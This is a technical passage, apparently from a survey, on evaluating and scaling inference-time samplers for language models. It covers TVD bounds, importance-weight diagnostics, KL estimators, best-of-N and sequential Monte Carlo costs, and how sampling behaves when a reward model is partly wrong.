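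If a sampler's outputs are independent, we can count its frequencies. The target's frequencies come from exact samples or weighted candidates. Eikema applied this to two kinds of restarted chain for the "amazing" filter, using 1,000 steps per output. One was an independent chain, and the other made small edits, where one in a hundred insertions and replacements used the word "amazing".

He collected ten sets of 10,000 outputs and read one set to look for obvious defects. He then chose to sort texts by whether they contained a line break, and measured the difference on the other nine sets. Using separate sets matters because a feature chosen for its unusual frequency in one set will often look less unusual in another.

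The editing chain had a TVD of at least 0.28. For the independent chain, the lower bound was 0.01, the same as the estimated TVD of quasi-rejection sampling with an equal number of candidates. The chain's actual TVD could be higher, however. The bound is also close to the noise level, since 10,000 exact samples would show an average difference of up to 0.004 by chance.

A small lower bound may only mean that we chose an uninformative feature. For quasi-rejection sampling with a cap of 5 in the four-kind example, comparing the shares of kind D gives the full TVD of 0.21, while comparing the shares of kind B gives only 0.05. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' bins record only the position of "amazing", so they can miss differences in other properties of the text.

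Using more bins can reveal more differences, but it also adds noise. If 10,000 exact samples fall into 1,000 equally likely bins, the measured TVD will be about 0.13 even though the true distance is zero. A practical alternative is a classifier trained to tell the sampler's outputs from target samples, which amounts to learning a single informative split into two bins. The fraction of new target samples it labels "target", minus the fraction of new sampler outputs it labels "target", estimates a lower bound on the TVD.

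Kurennoy and colleagues' lower bound for combined policies concerns the improvement over the uncorrected decoder, so it doesn't limit the divergence that remains.

### Why fluency and diversity scores are poor substitutes

Most papers on controlled generation report easier measures: how many outputs meet the constraint, how fluent they are and how much they vary. They usually measure fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a language model. A low value means predictable text. Self-BLEU measures how many phrases the outputs share, so a high value means little variety.

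Eikema and colleagues describe a sampler that does well on the first two measures but is nearly as far from the target as possible. The target is a distribution over biographies of scientists, half of them women. The sampler returns only two sentences, each half of the time. Both are fluent and about scientists, and one is about a woman, so the sampler meets the constraints perfectly and has excellent perplexity. But its TVD is close to 1, because the target gives almost no probability to those two sentences, and KL(p‖s) is infinite.

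Self-BLEU would expose this sampler, but Eikema points out that a small set of reasonably varied, high-probability texts could do well on all the usual measures. His results for "amazing" show how little these measures can reveal in practice:

| Sampler | Contain "amazing" | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | TVD from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned proposal | 62.9% | 61.7 | 85.8 | 0.67 |
| Quasi-rejection, 10 candidates per output | 100% | 61.8 | 86.8 | 0.27 |
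| Quasi-rejection, 1,000 candidates per output | 100% | 62.8 | 86.6 | 0.01 |
| Restarted independent chain, 1,000 steps | 100% | 63.4 | 86.7 | at least 0.01 |
| Restarted editing chain, 1,000 steps | 100% | 58.7 | 87.6 | at least 0.28 |

Between the two quasi-rejection settings, the TVD falls from 0.27 to 0.01, while the other three measures stay the same within their error bars. The editing chain has the lowest perplexity in the table, but its texts often contain long runs of repeated punctuation, which lower perplexity because they are easy to predict. The target also has a typical perplexity, and a sampler whose perplexity is well below that value is as wrong as one whose perplexity is well above it.

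### Effective sample size and the Pareto tail

Other diagnostics use the importance weights to judge whether a proposal is good enough. The effective sample size estimates how many unweighted target samples would be as informative as the N weighted candidates:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N if all weights are equal and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. As the pool grows, ESS/N approaches Z²/E_q[w²], which is 1/(1 + χ²). In the four-kind example this is 1/6.84, or about 15 percent.

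The Pareto diagnostic examines the largest weights more closely. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of long tails, to the largest weights in the pool. The estimated shape of the tail, k̂, indicates how quickly large weights become rare. A tail with shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so the weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), by Vehtari and colleagues, gives these guidelines:

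| Estimated shape k̂ | Behavior of importance sampling |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable |
| 1/3 to 0.5 | Finite variance, but errors grow as k̂ nears 0.5 |
| 0.5 to about 0.7 | Usable if the fitted tail replaces the largest raw weights |
| Above 0.7 | Unreliable, including the error estimates |

The paper also recommends a separate check on the weight times the feature's value for each feature of interest, because the feature's weighted average can be unstable even when the weights alone look stable.

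*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) uses k̂ to measure how well one distribution approximates another, even when nobody intends to reweight samples. Multiplying all weights by a constant doesn't change k̂, so the diagnostic doesn't need Z. A negative k̂ suggests that the weights are bounded. Weights of texts with bounded length are normally bounded anyway, so k̂ describes how they behave at the size of the pool, not a true infinite tail.

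### Missing parts of the target

Effective sample size and k̂ depend only on the weights in the pool, so both can look good when the pool misses part of the target. If 100 candidates from the four-kind example contain no response of kind D, the effective sample size is about 65. With one such response, it is about 15. The first pool misses a quarter of the target, yet its effective sample size is more than four times as large. Its largest weights are all 5, so k̂ would not indicate a long tail either.

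This can happen with any proposal that gives too little probability to part of the target. Suppose half of the target consists of texts that are at least 10,000 times as common in the target as in the proposal. These texts make up at most 0.005 percent of the proposal, so 100 candidates miss them all with probability at least 99.5 percent. The estimate of their share from the weighted pool is then zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general version of this result. They also show that, whatever the target, a rule that stops sampling when the estimated variance is small can stop too early. They doubt that any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate can solve the problem.

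Better checks use information from outside the pool. One such check is to draw candidates from a different proposal and compare the two estimates of Z. The better proposal from the section on the partition function produces kind D 10 percent of the time, so 100 candidates almost always include some. They would typically give an estimate near 2.05, compared with 1.57 from a pool without D. The difference is about 2.6 times its estimated standard error, which is enough to justify drawing a larger pool. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence if both proposals come from the same base model.

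Exact target samples provide a stronger test. Ten of them would include at least one D 94 percent of the time, and D's weight of 50 is ten times the largest weight in the deficient pool. Exact samples can also reveal a truncated proposal, because some of them will have zero probability under it.

For quasi-rejection sampling, exact samples from the target can also give an upper bound on the TVD. The TVD is at most the probability, under the target, that a text's weight exceeds the cap, and the fraction of exact samples with weights above the cap is an unbiased estimate of that probability. The roughly 150 GPT-2 samples that contained "Wikileaks" are exact samples from the filtered target. If none of them had a weight above the cap under the fine-tuned proposal, the TVD would be below about 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. Unlike the estimates from weighted candidates, this bound doesn't assume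 that the proposal covers the target well.

Without exact samples, we can still calculate the weight of any acceptable text, including one written by hand. A weight far above the pool's maximum proves that the pool missed something important for choosing the cap, but it doesn't measure how much of the target is missing from the pool.

Tracking the largest weight as the pool grows also helps. If it keeps rising, or if one candidate supplies a large share of the total weight, the estimates haven't settled. In a pool of 100 with one D, that D supplies 24 percent of the total weight. But a stable largest weight can be misleading, since 13 percent of pools of 200 in the four-kind example still have no D.

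### Distance from the base model

Work on fine-tuning usually reports KL(s‖a), the divergence of the new model's output from the base model. We can estimate it by drawing M texts from the new model and averaging the log-ratios:

KL(s‖a) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log(s(xᵢ)/a(xᵢ))

This estimate is unbiased, but individual terms are negative whenever the base model gives a text more probability than the new model does. The average can therefore be negative too, although the true divergence cannot. A widely used version, which Schulman proposed in 2020, adds a correction to each term:

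log(s(x)/a(x)) + a(x)/s(x) − 1

If the new model can produce every text that the base model can, a(x)/s(x) averages to 1 over texts from s, so the correction averages to zero. With the correction, each term is non-negative, because log t is never greater than t − 1.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this correction doesn't always lower the variance. In the four-kind example, it reduces the standard deviation of a single term from 1.52 to 0.87 when we sample from the target and measure its divergence from the base model. But it increases the standard deviation from 0.61 to 2.0 when we sample from the base model and measure its divergence from the target, because kind D is rare in the base model but has a ratio of 24.4.

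Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator based on Rao–Blackwellization, a standard technique that replaces part of a random quantity with its exact average. They draw complete texts from the new model as before. At each position t, however, they don't use the log-ratio of the one token that the model happened to choose. They calculate the KL divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions and add up the results:

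KL(s‖a) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ KL(s(· | prefixᵢₜ) ‖ a(· | prefixᵢₜ))

The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. It needs no extra model calls, because both models compute these distributions anyway. The only randomness left is in which prefixes appear. Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive movie reviews, and theirs was the most stable. The alternatives did not meaningfully reduce variance, and in some cases their variance was unbounded. Using their estimator during fine-tuning also made results more consistent between runs.

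The Rao–Blackwellized version requires next-token probabilities for the output distribution, which quasi-rejection sampling doesn't have. For that sampler, Eikema and colleagues estimate KL(s‖a) from the weighted pool. If the base model is the proposal and mᵢ = min(wᵢ, c), their formula becomes

KL(s‖a) ≈ Σᵢ mᵢ log mᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ − log Ẑ_c

In the four-kind example with a cap of 5, this is about 0.21 nats.

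KL from the base model measures how much the distribution has changed, but not whether it has moved towards the target. In the example, the target is 0.72 nats from the base model. A sampler that returned kind C 57 percent of the time and the other kinds in their original proportions would be almost the same distance from the base model, but its TVD from the target would be 0.35, nearly as large as the base model's 0.36.

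For a reward tilt, we can combine KL from the base model with the average reward to get the distance from the target. Rearranging the two expressions for the objective J in the first section gives

KL(s‖p) = KL(s‖a) − E_s[r(x)]/τ + log Z

This also works for a fine-tuned model, since the first two terms need only its own outputs. The remaining difficulty is estimating log Z. If the estimate comes from a pool without kind D, the model appears 0.27 nats closer to the target than it is.

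## How cost grows with divergence from the base model

A rule that returns one of N candidates can make a text at most N times as frequent as it is under the proposal. If s is the distribution of the output, s(x)/q(x) is therefore at most N for every text, and so is its average on a logarithmic scale:

KL(s‖q) ≤ log N

This limit applies to importance resampling, restarted chains, best-of-N and any other selection rule, even one that uses the exact target distribution. For a sampler with acceptance rate A, the limit is log(1/A) nats. A divergence of 5 nats from the base model requires at least 148 candidates per text, 10 nats requires 22,000, and 20 nats requires 485 million.

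### How far best-of-N moves

Best-of-N uses almost the whole allowance. Suppose that two candidates never have the same reward, and let u be a response's quantile, the share of base-model responses that score lower. Quantiles of single responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the highest of N has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio s(x)/q(x) for a response at quantile u. The average of log u for the highest of N is −1/N, so

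KL(s‖q) = log N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The result is always within 1 nat of the limit. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* recounts that several papers used this formula as an exact value, until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound. Ties make the difference, as the four-kind example shows:

| Candidates N | Limit, log N | Best-of-N without ties | Best-of-N in the four-kind example |
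|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 4.60 |

Once every batch contains a response of kind D, drawing more candidates doesn't change the output distribution. Kind D makes up 1 percent of the proposal, so the divergence can't exceed log 100, or 4.61 nats. Similarly, for a pass-or-fail reward with success rate v, the divergence of best-of-N from the base model can't exceed log(1/v). Reporting the formula's value for such a reward overstates how far the output distribution has moved.

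### Three costs for one target

The log N limit bounds how far the output can move in any direction. The number of candidates needed for a particular target depends on the ratio p(x)/q(x) for texts from that target. This ratio can be summarized in three ways, each corresponding to a different task.

The geometric mean of the ratio is exp(KL(p‖q)), roughly the number of candidates needed before typical texts from the target start to appear. The arithmetic mean is 1 + χ², the number of weighted candidates equivalent to one unweighted sample when we estimate averages. The maximum is R, the mean number of candidates per exact sample in rejection sampling with the tightest cap. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, which never exceeds the maximum, so exp(KL(p‖q)) ≤ 1 + χ² ≤ R.

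| Target and proposal | exp(KL(p‖q)) | 1 + χ² | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-kind example | 2.1 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| Biographies of scientists, half women, from the base model | about 100 | 194 | 357 |
| Texts with "amazing", from the base model | 435 | 435 | 435 |

For a hard filter with the base model as proposal, every acceptable text has the same ratio, so the three costs coincide.

The biography figures follow from the shares given earlier. Female scientists make up 0.14 percent of the base model's biographies and other scientists 1.66 percent, and the target gives each group half. The ratios are therefore 0.5/0.0014 = 357 and 0.5/0.0166 = 30, and

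KL(p‖q) = ½ log 357 + ½ log 30 = 4.6 nats

(Eikema's own estimates put R at about 380.)

A budget of 100 candidates would not make the sampler accurate, though, because no selection rule could raise the share of female scientists above 100 × 0.14 percent = 14 percent, which leaves a TVD of at least 0.36. The exponential of the KL divergence gives a scale for the budget, but the error at that budget depends on how much the ratio varies.

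Chatterjee and Diaconis make this precise for weighted averages. Let the number of candidates be exp(KL(p‖q) + t). For a feature whose mean square under the target is at most 1, the average error of the estimate is then at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log(p(x)/q(x)) > KL(p‖q) + t/2)

where x is a text from the target. The bound is small if t is large and few texts have log-ratios far above the mean. Conversely, with exp(KL(p‖q) − t) candidates, the chance that Ẑ reaches even half of Z is at most e^(−t/2) plus twice the probability that a target text's log-ratio is below KL(p‖q) − t/2. If the log-ratio stays close to its mean, the estimate changes from useless to reliable around exp(KL) candidates.

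The theorem gives the right exponent but is a poor guide to how many candidates to draw, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they didn't try to make the constants tight. Reducing the first term to 0.1 requires e^t to be 10,000, which means about 20,000 candidates in the four-kind example. By the chi-squared formula, 584 candidates are enough for a 10 percent relative error in Ẑ. For long texts, the chi-squared formula gives the larger number, because a few extreme ratios can make the variance enormous even when most batches give good estimates.

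To estimate a rare feature's probability within a small relative error, we need about exp(KL(p′‖q)) candidates, where p′ is the target restricted to texts with that feature. This number is 100 for kind D, whereas the same formula gives only 2.1 for the target as a whole.

Reward tilts show how quickly the costs separate. Suppose that rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting shifts their mean by σ²/τ without changing their spread. A gain of k standard deviations then has a KL divergence of k²/2, and 1 + χ² is exp(k²):

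| Gain in reward | KL(p‖q) | exp(KL(p‖q)) | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 4 standard deviations | 8 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |

The maximum ratio is infinite in this model. The gain grows with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain quadruples the divergence and raises exp(KL) to its fourth power. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reports that experiments with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning have also found this square-root growth.

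### Cutting off the largest ratios

Between typical texts and exact samples there is a range of compromises. Approximate rejection sampling chooses a cut-off B for p(x)/q(x) and gives up on representing texts above it in full. Block and Polyanskiy analyzed this trade in 2023, and Kurennoy and colleagues prove a version with explicit constants. Let

t_B = Σₓ max(0, p(x) − B·q(x))

be the part of the target's probability that lies above the cut-off. Since no rule can give a text more than N·q(x), every rule that returns one of N candidates has a TVD of at least t_N. For the independent Metropolis–Hastings chain, the TVD is at most

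t_B + (1 − (1 − t_B)/B)ᴺ

for every choice of B. The proof imagines a chain that caps its ratios at B. This chain approaches the capped target at a rate set by B, and the capped target is t_B away from the real one. The ordinary chain, which uses the original weights, is at least as close, so nobody has to choose B in practice.

For small t_B, about B·log(1/ε) candidates reduce the error to t_B + ε. In the four-kind example, only kind D has a ratio above ten, so the lower bound for ten candidates is 0.244 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.14. Quasi-rejection sampling attains exactly this bound when it uses ten candidates per output on average.

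The cut-off B, and so the sampling budget, depends on whether we know R, χ² or only the KL divergence. If we know R, we can set B = R, which makes t_B zero and the budget R·log(1/ε). If we know only χ², t_B is at most (1 + χ²)/(4B), so the cut-off has to grow like (1 + χ²)/ε. If we know only the KL divergence, Markov's inequality limits t_B to about KL(p‖q)/log B, and the cut-off may have to be as large as exp(KL(p‖q)/ε). Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the guaranteed budget when χ² is known, but squares it when only KL is known. A target with a modest KL divergence can still put a tenth of its probability on texts that the proposal almost never produces.

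### The critical budget

For long texts, the range between failure and success becomes simple to describe. Kurennoy and colleagues consider a sequence of problems in which the log-ratio log(p(x)/q(x)) of target texts has center d and a spread s that grows without limit. After subtracting d and dividing by s, the log-ratio approaches some fixed distribution, such as the normal. If the budget satisfies

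log N = d + b·s

approximately, for a fixed number b, then the smallest TVD that any selection rule can achieve approaches the probability that the standardized log-ratio exceeds b. In other words, the error is the share of the target whose log-ratio is above log N.

Texts with ratios above N have so little probability under the proposal that a batch usually contains none of them, so no rule can return one. Texts with ratios well below N appear often enough for their weights to correct their proportions. Because the spread grows, hardly any of the target's probability lies between these two ranges.

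Kurennoy and colleagues apply the theorem to a response made of many independent copies of their two-token example from the first section. The step-by-step decoder's bias in the first token, 5/8 instead of 1/2, adds 0.032 nats per copy to KL(p‖q). The center d is the KL divergence in this case, although the theorem doesn't require that. For 1,000 copies, or 2,000 tokens, the divergence is 32.3 nats and the standard deviation of the log-ratio is 8.1. The limiting formula gives these approximate errors:

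| Candidates | Smallest possible TVD |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.84 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.50 |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.16 |
| 10²¹ | 0.02 |

Going from almost complete failure to moderate accuracy requires a sampling budget ten million times larger, but on the logarithmic scale this is a fairly narrow change, from 24 to 40.

Both the Metropolis–Hastings chain and importance resampling reach the limiting error, so the chain's advantage over resampling, which was large for short responses and similar policies, disappears to leading order here. A better selection rule can't help, because the limit holds even for rules that use complete information about both distributions. Lowering the error at the same budget requires drawing candidates from a different distribution. The theorem is asymptotic and concerns TVD only, so it doesn't rule out useful differences between samplers at moderate lengths or in KL divergence.

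### Length

The repeated example also shows what happens when every part of a text needs a small correction. KL divergences of independent parts add up, so the costs multiply:

| Copies of the two-token example | exp(KL(p‖q)) | 1 + χ² | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 100 | 25 | 635 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁸ | 10¹²⁵ |

All three columns grow exponentially, at different rates. Chatterjee and Diaconis find the same pattern for repeated coin tosses with different biases, and they use it to argue that making the variance small can take far more samples than good performance requires. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token, too small to notice in any single choice, adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and requires on the order of 22,000 candidates.

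The additive reward model in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the equivalent result for best-of-N. In this model, tokens are independent, each has a reward between 0 and 1, and the text's reward is their average. This average varies less in longer texts, so the chance that one text beats the mean by ε is at most exp(−2mε²), where m is the length in tokens. A gain of 0.1 takes at least about 7 candidates for 100 tokens, but around 500 million for 1,000 tokens. If each token's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, choosing the better of two candidates for each token raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75 at any length. Real tokens are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, and few rewards are averages over tokens.

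Longer texts don't necessarily require more samples. When the base model is the proposal and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the log-ratio of a reward-tilted target to the proposal never exceeds 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, the ratio is at most e², or about 7.4, for a sentence or a book. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with length only when the target differs from the proposal throughout the text, for instance in style, or when a fine-tuned proposal has small errors at every token.

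Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which a long sequence needs few samples. The target is uniform over paths that cross a square grid in n steps right and n steps up. The proposal tosses a coin at each step until the path reaches an edge, which forces the remaining steps. This is the same as generating a random string of zeros and ones with a mask that ensures it contains n of each. The proposal differs from the target mainly near the end, so exp(KL(p‖q)) is about √(πn)/4, or 14 for a path of 2,000 steps.

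### Correcting partial texts

When the difference does build up along the text, a sampler can avoid exponential growth in the number of draws by correcting the difference as it arises. Suppose each of 100 steps needs two draws on average to correct. A sampler that corrects each step before going on uses an average of 200 draws in total. One that waits for the complete text may need all 100 corrections to succeed at once, which could require generating up to 2¹⁰⁰ texts on average.

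This approach solves the repeated two-token example exactly. Before choosing the first token of each pair, the sampler looks one token ahead and weights each branch by its total score, which restores the even odds. The number of model evaluations then grows linearly with length, so 1,000 copies take thousands of evaluations instead of generating around 10¹⁴ complete candidates.

This works because one token of lookahead is enough to compute ψ, the average score factor over all possible endings. For most targets, ψ is impractical to compute, so the sampler uses a value estimate V̂, a network or heuristic that predicts ψ from a partial text (known in work on reasoning as a process reward model). The sampler extends the text by a token or a sentence at a time, choosing each extension with probability proportional to its base model probability times V̂. Several papers from 2026 study how accurate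 V̂ must be to avoid exponential computation.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the accuracy of V̂ by its consistency from one step to the next. The exact ψ of a partial text equals the average ψ of its one-step extensions under the base model. They assume that V̂ satisfies this equation within a factor of 1 + ε everywhere, and they call ε the Bellman error. They also assume that no single step changes V̂ by more than a factor of L.

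Under the second assumption alone, any sampler with a TVD of at most 1/3 provably needs on the order of L^(2T/3) operations in the worst case, where T is the number of steps. The sampler may draw continuations from the base model and query V̂ any number of times, but it can output only texts that it has generated step by step. If the Bellman error is at most ε, the lower bound falls to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 100 steps, this factor is about 575 at ε = 0.1 and 1.9 at ε = 0.01. If ε is of order 1/T, the bound no longer grows exponentially with T.

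Matching upper bounds show that particular methods achieve this. The simplest method follows V̂ at every step and never corrects the finished text, and its TVD is at most 2Tε. Once ε exceeds 1/(2T), this bound is above 1, the largest possible TVD, so it guarantees nothing. Zhu and Lu conclude that the method then fails to improve on the base model, but an upper bound can't establish that.

Sequential Monte Carlo reaches a TVD of δ if the number of partial texts it runs in parallel is at least

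L⁶·T·(1 + ε)^(6(T−1))/(2δ)

With ε of order 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded and the total work grows like L⁶T²/δ, but the constants are large. For T = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 12 million partial texts when ε = 0.01 and 32,000 when ε = 0. These numbers are sufficient, but nothing suggests that practical problems need so many.

Zhu and Lu's other method uses V̂ to build a better proposal for the independent Metropolis–Hastings chain described earlier. At each step it draws a pool of continuations from the base model, picks one in proportion to V̂, and records the pool's average value. The chain uses these averages to compute the acceptance ratio for the complete text, and corrects the remaining error. The computation grows as LT³, up to logarithmic factors. It increases only logarithmically as the target TVD shrinks, while sequential Monte Carlo needs ten times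 the computation to reduce TVD tenfold.

### Errors that accumulate and errors that don't

Requiring a small Bellman error at each step is strict, because it must hold for every partial text, and an estimate can be good without it. If V̂ is alternately 50 percent too high and 50 percent too low, its Bellman error is large at each step, but it stays within 50 percent of the true value. Small errors can also compound, so if V̂ gains an extra 1 percent at every step, it is wrong by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps.

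Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, work with the overall error instead. For each length h, they compare the correct distribution over partial texts with the one that V̂ implies, and require the chi-squared divergence between them to be at most some constant C. This is a condition on the average text, so V̂ can be badly wrong in rare places. They also require that no step raise the true ψ by more than a factor of K. Sequential Monte Carlo with N partial texts of H steps then has a TVD of at most

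√(H²·K·(C + 1)/N)

The computation therefore remains polynomial even if the estimate is off by a constant factor throughout. Even with a perfect estimate, though, a sharper form of the bound requires two million partial texts to guarantee a TVD of 0.1 when H = 100 and K = 2.

Some of that computation is due to the algorithm. Golowich and colleagues prove that sequential Monte Carlo can need on the order of √H partial texts even when V̂ is exact, although a single text that follows the exact rule would be enough. The duplication step adds noise because each text's chance of being copied depends on the other texts. Their modified version uses rejection at each step. It repeatedly picks a surviving text, extends it, and keeps the extension with probability proportional to V̂(new)/V̂(old), until it has N survivors. One text is then enough if V̂ is exact, and a constant number is enough if V̂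 is nearly exact.

They also prove a lower bound for all methods that choose which partial texts to keep without using values from later steps. If V̂ is wrong by up to a constant factor, log H/(4 log log H) partial texts are not enough in the worst case once H is sufficiently large. This bound shows that, without lookahead, the number of partial texts needed in the worst case grows with length. But it grows so slowly, reaching only about 1.3 for a million steps, that it hardly affects how many to keep in practice.

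To test whether these conditions predict real errors, Golowich and colleagues needed a target that they could sample directly. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, taking its distribution under one prompt as the base and its distribution under another as the target. The ratio of the model's probabilities under the two prompts then gives the exact ψ. With 32 partial texts, the sampling error rose as V̂ became less accurate in one experiment, and as the divergence between the base and target grew in another. Their measure of sampling error compares average log-probabilities under two prompts, so it could miss other differences between the distributions.

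The result was different on mathematics problems, where a small Qwen model wrote the solutions and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model supplied V̂. With 32 partial texts, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of the 500 problems in a standard test set. But when the researchers varied how sharply V̂ separates good from bad partial solutions on ten problems, the settings with larger chi-squared divergence often had higher accuracy. They suspect that a sharper V̂ removes more wrong solutions but also loses some correct ones. That loss would matter if the sampler should return all correct solutions in the right proportions, but not if the user needs only one correct answer.

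### Learned caps for each step

Rejection sampling needs a cap at each step, and using a single cap for all partial texts wastes most of the draws. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, consider value estimates whose logarithm lies between −b and b. A single cap of e^b gives exact samples from the process that V̂ defines, but each step can take up to e^(2b) draws. For rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 at τ = 0.1, b is 5 and the worst case is about 22,000 draws per step.

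Madhow and colleagues instead train a function that sets the cap from the current partial output. It sets higher caps for more promising outputs, so few draws are wasted. The sampler accepts a continuation with probability min(1, V̂/cap), which is quasi-rejection sampling applied one step at a time. The user chooses δ, and the function is trained to set caps that V̂ exceeds with probability at most δ. The method is named after the Chernoff bound, which uses the average of an exponential to limit the probability of large values, and which here turns the δ requirement into an objective for training the network.

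The distance from the process defined by V̂ is at most about δ times a sum over the steps, whose terms depend on how much V̂ varies among the possible continuations. Errors in V̂ add up to e^(2b)/2 times the square root of the summed mean squared errors of log V̂. With b = 5 the multiplier is about 11,000, so the theorem guarantees a TVD below 0.1 from this source only if that square root is below about 0.00001. For strong tilts, the guarantee is therefore much more useful for the rejection step than for the value estimate.

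The method applies to any model that generates its output in steps. The experiments use diffusion models, which start from noise or masked text and refine it repeatedly. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the learned caps achieved rewards similar to those of best-of-N with a seventh of the model queries, and similar to those of ordinary rejection sampling with less than a twelfth. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, they matched best-of-N with 20 to 40 percent fewer queries for a fixed prompt. These counts leave out the compute used to generate the training data and fit the value estimate and the caps, which is easier to justify when it is spread over many outputs.

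## Sampling when the reward is partly wrong

The distances in the earlier sections measure how close a sampler gets to its target, but not whether the reward that defines the target is correct. Developers usually train a reward model on judgments of ordinary responses, so its scores are least reliable for unusual ones. An exact sampler reproduces the effects of these scoring errors because they are part of the target.

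Suppose the reward model in the four-kind example is wrong only about kind D. It gives these responses a reward of 3.91, but their true reward is 0.

| Sampler | Share of kind D | Mean estimated reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Exact tilt, τ = 2 | 6% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Exact tilt, τ = 1 | 24% | 1.44 | 0.49 |
| Exact tilt, τ = 0.5 | 87% | 3.55 | 0.15 |
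| Best-of-N, N = 4 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Best-of-N, N = 20 | 18% | 1.92 | 1.20 |
| Best-of-N, N = 100 | 63% | 3.07 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-N, N = 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.91 | 0.00 |

The estimated reward r̂ keeps rising as τ falls or N grows, while the true reward r* rises at first and then falls. For the tilt, the derivative of the mean true reward with respect to 1/τ is the covariance of r̂ and r* under the target. Lowering τ therefore helps only as long as higher-rated responses tend to be better among the sampler's outputs at that τ. In the example, this stops being true just above τ = 1.

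A less accurate sampler can achieve a higher mean true reward. With a cap of 5 and the τ = 1 tilt as its target, quasi-rejection sampling returns fewer responses of kind D than exact sampling does. Its mean true reward is 0.63, compared with 0.49 for exact sampling.

### A fixed target and a moving one

With a fixed τ, importance resampling converges to a fixed target distribution as N grows. At τ = 1, its mean true reward approaches 0.49. Best-of-N has no fixed target, because each increase in N moves its output further towards the highest estimated rewards. Choosing N for best-of-N therefore also determines how strongly the estimated reward affects the output.

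A fixed target guarantees stability but not quality. In this example, no value of τ gives the tilt a mean true reward above 0.49, while best-of-N reaches 1.20 at N = 20. The example is deliberately harsh, because the reward model is wrong only about kind D, which it rates highest. If kind D really were worth 3.91, best-of-N would keep improving with N.

### The loss that no sampler can avoid

Huang and colleagues study how much true reward any method must lose because of reward errors. In their model of the problem, an algorithm draws N responses from the base model and learns each one's probability and estimated reward, but never its true reward. Its cost is N. They measure the quality of the reward model by its mean squared error on base-model responses:

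ε² = E_a[(r̂(x) − r*(x))²]

They judge the output against a comparison policy π*, which can be any distribution over responses that one would like to match. The regret is the mean true reward of π* minus that of the output. It depends on how well the base model covers the responses that π* favors:

C = E_π*[π*(x)/a(x)]

This coverage coefficient, C, is one plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the base model. A high value means poor coverage. If the base model is right 1 percent of the time and π* is the base model conditioned on a correct answer, C is 100.

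Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are cases in which the regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

for any value of C from 16 up to the largest that the base model allows. More candidates can't remove this loss. A simple case shows where it comes from. Divide the responses into C equally likely groups and give them all the same estimated reward. In reality, one group is better than the others by ε√C. The mean squared error is then (1/C)·(ε√C)² = ε², and a policy that returns only the good group has coverage C. Nothing the algorithm can observe identifies that group, so for at least one choice of the good group it returns a good response with probability at most 1/C. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the hidden difference is 1, the whole range of a pass-or-fail reward.

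### Why best-of-N degrades

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the damage in the other direction. If the output distribution s has coverage C_s, meaning the average of s(x)/a(x) over its own responses, then

E_s|r̂(x) − r*(x)| ≤ √(C_s·ε²)

Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as frequent, so its C_s is at most N. The reward model therefore overestimates the reward of best-of-N's output by at most √(N·ε²) on average. In the example, ε² is 0.153, so the limit at N = 100 is 3.9, and the actual overestimate is 2.5.

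Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N, up to a constant factor, by

R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term reflects good responses that the batch may lack, and it shrinks as N grows. The second reflects reward errors, and it grows with N. With the best compromise, the regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3), and a matching lower bound shows that best-of-N can't do better in general. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 then leads to a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

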